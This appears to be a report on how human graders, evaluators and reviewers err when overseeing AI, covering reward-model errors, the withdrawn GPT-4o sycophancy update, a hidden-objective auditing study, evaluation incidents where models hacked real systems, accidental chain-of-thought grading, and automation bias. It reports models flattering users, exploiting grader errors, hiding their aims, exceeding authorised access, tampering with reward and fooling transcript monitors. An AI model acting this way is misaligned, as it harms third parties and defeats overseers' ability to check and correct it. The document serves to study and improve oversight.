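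The table is therefore good evidence that careful graders can become worse at judging a model after the model is trained on rewards given without a way to check its answers. It does not reliably show how large the effect is in ordinary training, especially when truthful answers would get a high reward.

### Graders who see only part of the work

Graders of AI agents often have the same problem as Wen and colleagues' reward models, because much of what an agent does is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of training in this case. In one example, a grader reads the log of an agent installing software, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages.

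Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 6 points, an open failure −4, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −5, because somebody will have to track down the fault later. Installing openly is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5, so the agent should leave the error messages on.

The grader cannot tell from a silent log whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, she values a silent log at −0.5. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 2.75 points on average, and training on her choices teaches the agent to suppress them. To prevent this, she would have to believe that more than 80 per cent of silent logs came from hidden failures.

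Graders can also make mistakes by being too suspicious. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no message, a grader may take the lack of output to mean that the agent skipped the installation. The agent can then get a higher reward by printing long, unnecessary logs.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by increasing how much the grader overestimates its work. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to stop her underestimating its work. Neither term implies an intention to deceive. Their theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the grader sees. In those cases, if the behaviour that looks best to her is not actually the best, training the agent towards it must produce at least one of these failures.

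The theorem assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons would not help. A developer could try to correct for what the grader believes when she reads a log, but even perfect knowledge of her beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the developer cannot learn from her choices how much she would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

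If graders score merges in the customer database on an approval screen that shows only ten records, training does not reward the agent for protecting any others. Graders should see the state of the database after each merge, at least in a sample of cases. Developers may still want to keep the agent's chain of thought from graders, and the next section covers its accidental exposure among other set-up errors.

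### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

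The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published this early assessment a week after the release and gave no figures for the size of each effect.

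Before the launch, the new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

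The user trial was a weak check on this error because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, both the training reward and the trial result go up. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they did not depend on users' ratings, so they could reveal a problem that the ratings hid.

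The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

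This is stronger evidence than Wen and colleagues' experiment that feedback can mislead training in a real product, but the feedback came from ordinary users rather than paid graders. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. A user may reward an answer for being pleasant, whereas a grader is instructed to judge its quality.

Sycophancy can also interfere with later checks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases. A reviewer who asks this question may mistake a sycophantic change for a correction. The paper suggests training on human feedback as the cause but does not test this directly.

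### When the grader's errors become the aim

Faulty grading can teach a model bad habits. If the model has information about the grader's weaknesses, it could also learn to do whatever the grader scores highly, including things it has never been rewarded for.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced such a model. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and memos that presented these errors as real. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, leaving the other five out of this stage. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

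The model also began to exploit the five held-out errors. When a news article in its prompt described a new error, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks, it sometimes exploited that one too. It did so more often than when similar articles described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Models not trained on the made-up documents showed much less of this behaviour. Fixing the 47 errors one by one would therefore probably not have removed the model's aim.

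Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour and more than 90 per cent of the 52 errors. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all succeeded.

Three of the four teams found the cause of the model's behaviours. One was a single researcher, who took 90 minutes. This researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and found a feature linked to reward-model errors. A second team used the same tool and took 31 researcher-hours. The third team worked without it and took ten researcher-hours, first prompting the model to reveal suspicious phrases and then searching the training data for related terms. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, worked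 for more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the cause and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours.

The audit was easier than a real one might be because documents in the training data spelled out the errors, but it was harder in that Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its aim. Auditing methods have since improved. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose scores rose during finetuning. On a model with the same 52 errors, it picked out words such as "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". The experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that a systematic grading error can become an aim that extends beyond the original errors, but not how often this happens when nobody plans it.

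### Choices for whoever runs the grading

Expert graders help most when the errors are visible to someone who knows the subject. They still make mistakes, however. Wen and colleagues' graders were experienced and had completed training with practice examples, yet between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the task, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Experts also need a way to act on doubts they cannot yet prove, and the GPT-4o testers had none.

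More time helps a grader who has the evidence but hasn't reached it, but not one whose log leaves out the failed installation. Several people working without a time limit produced the reference answers for the story questions, and a company could grade a small sample the same way to see what hurried graders miss.

Checks against known answers measure a grader's errors directly, but the result depends on which questions are used. The biased graders in the earlier example would score 100 per cent on questions they can check and zero on the rest. A useful set therefore includes questions that graders cannot settle under normal conditions, with answers from people who had more time or fuller records. The method cannot cover tasks to which nobody knows the answer. The person running the grading should repeat the check with outputs from the latest model, since a miss rate of 41 per cent before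 training may rise to 65 per cent afterwards.

Recording disagreement shows which judgements are uncertain and guards against treating a narrow majority as a consensus. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because graders can make the same error. On the programming task, graders' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the correct answers. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between graders would have been about 0.24.

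Graders should also not lose money for saying that they cannot tell. Wen and colleagues paid programming graders $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for answering "unsure", so a grader with no idea could earn $5 on average by guessing and claiming certainty. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. In ordinary grading, this scheme would lead graders to give confident labels when they lacked evidence. If graders can abstain instead, the model is no longer trained on wrong guesses about those cases, but its behaviour on them then depends on how it generalises from the cases graders could check. AI assistance, discussed later under reducing errors, may let graders check more cases.

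## Mistakes in setting up tests, training and monitoring

The people who build an oversight arrangement make errors too. They decide what a test environment can connect to, what a grader sees and which events raise an alarm, and whoever runs the later checks usually takes those settings as given. An error in one of these settings is a latent condition, and everyone who relies on the setting works from a false premise. At the company with the customer database, an engineer might connect the test environment to the live database, thinking it is a copy. The testers would then let the agent delete any record, believing this could do no harm.

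### A test environment with an open internet connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must find secret information hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests, supplied the environments.

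Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six, across three incidents, had led to unauthorised access. Four of the six affected the same organisation, and in these a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything either.

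Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it began the review and had identified the three incidents by 24 July.

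Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity, so ordinary monitoring tools flag behaviour that the test is meant to produce.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 100 transcripts picked at random would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of including one of the six. The connection was presumably also open in many runs in which the model never misused it, so trying once to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have been a much easier way to find the fault than searching transcripts for harm.

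Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began;
- monitoring the evaluation logs in real time;
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, at both companies;
- telling the model clearly which systems were in and out of scope.

It adds that the models might have behaved differently around real systems if the prompt had told them that they did have internet access.

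A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is configured correctly and that each exercise can be solved, because an agent that cannot reach its target will often look for another way. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply when somebody misconfigures the environment. A statement such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false.

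### Errors in the investigation

In a September reassessment, Anthropic reported that its July review had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. It had delegated the search to an AI agent. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs and meant the problem began about three months earlier than the July review had found. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

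Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It had based this explanation on the models' chains of thought. Researchers then re-ran the models from points within the incidents and varied the evidence that the environment was real. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worries Anthropic most, kept attacking when researchers made this evidence clearer and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

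A more accurate prompt might therefore not have stopped Mythos 5. It might have helped with another model, Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Reasoning based on the false premise could also mislead a monitor that read it later. Anthropic reviewed the Mythos 5 incident with a language model that reads transcripts after the event. This monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the share rose to about 50 per cent. Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not work in every case, however. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the same monitor raised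 a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning.

### One supplier, several laboratories

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests that Irregular ran. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the three had the same name as the fictional company in the test.

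That detail matches Irregular's account. Irregular says its engineers ran a background check on the fictional company name they chose, but the name still matched a little-known real domain. A few of its customers' models then targeted the real site. Irregular says the disclosures that followed Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson saying the same about Google.

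There is good evidence that unintended internet access in Irregular's tests led to the incidents at all three laboratories. The evidence that the incidents also shared one faulty scenario is weaker, because it comes mostly from Irregular, which has an interest in showing that it made one error rather than several, and Meta's statement does not mention a company name. The problem at Anthropic was certainly wider than one scenario, because its first three incidents each involved a different one.

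Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. If each of three laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of testing in an environment that somebody has wrongly left open, the chance that all three do so is one in a million when their environments are built separately, but one in a hundred when they share one. An outside evaluator gives a laboratory a view independent of its own staff, but if several laboratories share an evaluator, their tests are not independent of one another. Comparing results may not expose the fault, because every laboratory's test contains it.

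Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because one discovery can lead to a repair for every customer. Irregular told the affected laboratories about the problem in late July, within days of hearing from Anthropic. A laboratory that hires an outside evaluator should ask which parts of the environment it shares with other customers, and test the most dangerous assumptions itself.

### Misjudging what belongs in training

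Mythos 5 may have behaved worse than other models partly because of a decision about its training. Anthropic had early versions of a few exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model gets a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round it. Staff were unsure about the quality of these exercises, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

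Anthropic therefore trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the differences between the two versions may not be due to the exercises alone.

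Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training on a broader set of them. The copy averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Staff had compared the two versions before choosing, so the decision was closer to a misjudgement than to carelessness. But their tests never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real, so staff had little chance of seeing this weakness.

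People can also put faulty tasks into training by accident. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments, which combine a task with a way of scoring it, faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month from April and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including exploitable scoring, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had caught some of the faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left those environments in training too long.

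Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments whose scoring could be exploited, to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The faults were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary training, so the experiment indicates what kind of damage to expect but not how much.

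### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

While vetting its training environments, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought. The scoring process, which often uses another language model as the grader, had received the models' reasoning as well as their answers and actions. This affected 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its training software. An earlier, separate technical error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training.

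Developers try to avoid putting direct training pressure on a model's chain of thought because they want to use it later to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks in 100 and writes "I'll fake the result" each time. A grader that can read this gives those attempts a low score. Training then makes cheating with an admission rarer, but the model could improve its score either by cheating less or by leaving out the sentence. If it still cheats on 10 tasks but admits it on only one, a monitor that looks for admissions will report a 90 per cent fall in cheating. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI say direct training pressure is one way chains of thought could become less useful for monitoring, and describe avoiding it as an ongoing company commitment.

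OpenAI made the same error. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on chains of thought, applied it to past training runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes.

The exposure may have done little damage. Anthropic's larger error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If the reward depended only on whether the model completed the task, its reasoning would not have changed the score. But a language-model grader may well mark down an attempt when the reasoning mentions cheating, even if it is told to judge only the result. The type of task does not show whether this happened, so it would have to be checked empirically.

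OpenAI investigated that question for its own models and found no clear harm. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards. A score for how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that score, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

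Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the error had raised. The remaining concern is about rare cases. For example, a model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader might lower the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, where 1.5 per cent of episodes were affected, that would be 15 episodes in a million. The average reward would barely change, and the monitoring score might not change at all, but over a very long training run the model could still learn not to mention the goal. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. The reviewer also points out that outsiders have to trust OpenAI on several points because it did not share the evidence for them.

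These errors may therefore be harmless, but they still reveal weaknesses in the processes that allowed them. Redwood Research quotes two researchers who argued, in response to Anthropic's errors, that a developer's safety assessments become untrustworthy if it cannot be confident that training goes according to plan. They also expect such errors to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems. Anthropic has since introduced technical safeguards against accidental training on chains of thought, and requires environments to conform to an agreed specification.

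### What an audit of 100 episodes can find

A simple way to look for such an error is to inspect randomly chosen episodes. If a share f of all episodes is faulty, the chance that n random episodes include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, an auditor who samples 100 at random has a 99.98 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty episode. At the 1.5 per cent that OpenAI found for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is 78 per cent. If only 0.01 per cent are faulty, it is about 1 per cent, and the auditor would need to sample about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

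An inspector may read a faulty episode without recognising the fault. If she spots each faulty episode with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. With f at 8 per cent and q at 10 per cent, 100 episodes give a 55 per cent chance, even though about eight of them contain the fault. If she does not know that graders should never see the reasoning, q is zero. She could read all eight, find the reasoning clear and the scores sensible, and report no problems.

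Random sampling is also inefficient when faults cluster. If a misconfiguration affects every episode from one environment, and that environment supplies one episode in 10,000, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly miss it. Inspecting one episode from each environment will always include an affected episode. The auditor may still need to sample particular stages of training, since an error that appears only near the end will not show up in an early episode.

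### A routine for checking the set-up

Whoever is responsible for a set-up should write down the assumptions that later checks rely on and test each one directly. If an environment should be isolated, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside it. If a grader should not see the chain of thought, she can replace the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the scores shift by more than they do when the grader scores the same episode twice. This test will miss very small effects, so she should also read the exact text the grader receives. For the customer database, she can change an invented record in the test copy and check that the live database stays the same.

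Each assumption needs one named owner, especially when two organisations share the work and each might think the other has checked it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A supplier can still run the test, but the owner should see the result before the evaluation starts.

The check should run automatically on every environment, because people tire of repeating it and small samples miss rare faults. A failed check should also block the run. Somebody in a hurry could ignore a warning, and Irregular says its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A false alarm that blocks a run could use up much of that time, so the owner needs a quick way to investigate failed checks and should record the reason for any override.

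The owner should repeat the check after every change to the environment, the prompt, the scoring code or the supplier. Some assumptions can become false even when none of these change. A company name that belonged to nobody when Irregular's engineers picked it could become a real domain the following week, so Irregular now recommends checking again before each run. The automated check itself can also break, so the owner should occasionally introduce a harmless fault, such as a connection to a dummy server, and confirm that the check stops the run.

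## Mistakes in reviewing recommendations and approving actions

Once a system is running, someone has to review its proposals and decide whether to accept them. A radiologist reads a scan beside an AI's diagnosis, a programmer approves the commands an agent wants to run, and the reviewer at the company with the customer database works through nearly 480 proposals a day. Reviewers can make mistakes even when others have chosen the right objective and set up the screens properly. Many of these mistakes happen because the system is usually right, which gives reviewers little reason to check and little practice at spotting faults.

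### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions with too little checking, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes this distinction from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

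Suppose the database agent marks some of its proposals as risky. The reviewer makes an error of omission if she reads only the marked ones and approves an unmarked deletion that destroys a customer's history. She makes an error of commission if she accepts the agent's recommendation to close an account even though the screen shows an order from last week.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether an aid meant to reduce human error can also cause new errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The students who had only their instruments outperformed those with the computer.

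*Automation*, a related report, compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid, and found that the aid, rather than general complacency, caused the errors of omission. The aid also made people slightly better at handling the events on which it made no mistake, so whether an aid helps overall depends partly on how often it fails.

### Long watches and rare faults

People who watch for an occasional signal get worse at it over time. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in 1948, prompted by the work of radar operators. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a plain dial in regular steps, and had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours.

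*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks from screening. In a vigilance task, the signal is brief, such as a double jump of a clock hand, and anyone who looks away will miss it. Somebody watching an agent's actions scroll past has the same problem. A reviewer with a queue of proposals is doing something closer to screening, since she can look at each one for as long as her schedule allows, as a radiologist can with a scan. The paper's example of screening is mammography in North America, which finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

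Rare faults are hard to catch even when they stay on the screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images of baggage for targets. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's ordinary workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. The cancers were the same in both settings, so harder scans cannot explain the difference.

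People miss rare targets partly because they inspect less of an image before deciding that it contains nothing, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. The paper cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly.

Slowing people down did not stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on each answer helped people find more of the rare ones. These bursts also produced more false alarms, so people may have become readier to report a target rather than better at seeing one.

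### Why a careful reviewer can miss most faults

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, which the theory treats as a number. For good cases, the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean −d/2, and for faulty cases one with mean d/2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The distance d between the means measures how well she can tell good from bad. She rejects any case whose number is above a threshold c, so a high c means that she needs strong evidence before she rejects anything. Then

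hit rate = Φ(d/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d/2 − c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The hit rate is the share of faults she catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases she wrongly stops.

Suppose d is 2 and she reviews 10,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are faulty. Her results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold c | Faults caught | Faults missed | False stops | Total errors |
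|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| None (approves everything) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A threshold of 2.3 gives the fewest errors. A case exactly at the best threshold must be equally likely to be faulty or good, since otherwise the reviewer could reduce her errors by moving the threshold. Good cases outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a faulty case must be 99 times as likely as a good one to produce an impression of that strength, c. The ratio between the two normal curves at c is e^(dc). With d = 2, setting this ratio equal to 99 gives c = ln(99)/2, or 2.30, and a hit rate of Φ(−1.30), which is just under 10 per cent.

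A reviewer who tries to make as few errors as possible will therefore miss 90 of the 100 faults, and she makes barely fewer errors overall than someone who approves everything without looking. She may miss so many because she is responding sensibly to rare faults and to an instruction that counts every error equally, not because she is lazy.

Most organisations would want a missed fault to count for more than a false stop, because it usually does more harm. To allow for this, they can multiply the ratio of good to faulty cases by the harm from a false stop divided by the harm from a miss. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best threshold is 0. The reviewer then catches 84 of the 100 faults but also stops 1,571 good cases.

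Faults are rarer still in the customer database, where 20 of each month's 10,000 proposals are harmful. With d at 2 and equal weights, a reviewer using the best threshold catches less than 2 per cent of them, or about one harmful action every three months. If a harmful action costs the company 100 times as much as a blocked good one, she should catch about 12 of the 20 and block about 356 good actions. A manager who wants her to catch more has to tell her what a miss costs and accept more false stops, or raise d by giving her better evidence.

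The model treats d as fixed, but a reviewer who looks at only half the screen has a lower d than one who reads all of it. We cannot tell from a miss rate alone whether a reviewer has a high threshold, poor evidence or too little time to look. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms such as "over-reliance" may lead managers to favour training or new procedures that do not address every cause of such misses.

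### Experts with an AI's advice

Experts often do better with an AI's help, even when some of their remaining errors come from trusting it. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to examine MRI scans of 200 knees for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament. In this crossover study, each clinician read the scans both with and without the AI. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with the AI, and the differences between clinicians shrank. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they still made with the AI.

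Over 200 knees, each clinician would average about 26 mistakes without the AI and seven with it, roughly three of which involved automation bias. This is a good result for a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on the clinician to catch the AI's errors, because her accuracy across all scans does not measure her accuracy when the AI is wrong.

People can review AI recommendations very badly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

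| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them. It still shows that experience offers only partial protection. A company also should not assume that reviewers will become warier after seeing a few bad suggestions, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's advice.

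Errors of omission also affect experts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which radiologists typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent of those the AI had failed to mark. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. A reviewer who sees no warning may therefore look less carefully than she would without AI.

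An explanation may not help a reviewer notice a faulty recommendation. In one study, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent when they received predictions from a deliberately biased AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy as 63.9 per cent when explanations came with the predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for a more complete form of reliance. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes it as giving up control of one's own thinking and adopting the AI's judgement as one's own. Someone with automation bias may still do some checking, but after a cognitive surrender there is no separate human judgement to compare with the AI's.

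### When two judgements are better than one

A person and an AI working together do not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which human–AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. It also cites studies in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones.

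A reviewer improves on an AI's answers only if she corrects more wrong answers than she introduces. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If she corrects six of the ten wrong answers but makes three of the right ones wrong, the final score is 93. If she corrects the same six but makes nine right ones wrong, it is 87. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for her to improve on it. If it answers 99 correctly, she can raise the score only by correcting the one wrong answer without introducing any errors.

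A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the AI does not. A database reviewer, for example, may remember that a school orders by post and keep its account even though it looks dormant. The AI can also supply what a person lacks. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung with an AI's help.

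AI advice can improve or worsen human judgement, depending on whether the advice is right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. If those effects stayed constant, the feedback would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For the students in the study, who gained 13 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, the break-even point is about 42 per cent.

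Most AI products would easily meet either standard, which helps explain why companies adopt them and users like them. But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes matters only when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the feedback made people less accurate than they had been without it.

### A test of 1,053 people approving commands

The studies of clinicians concern advice, but people overseeing AI agents often have to approve actions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, traditionally asked its users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company developed an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier based on a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions.

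In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers, and published an experiment to support the change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

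The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including all but six of those the testers rejected. Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's success rate did not change with session length.

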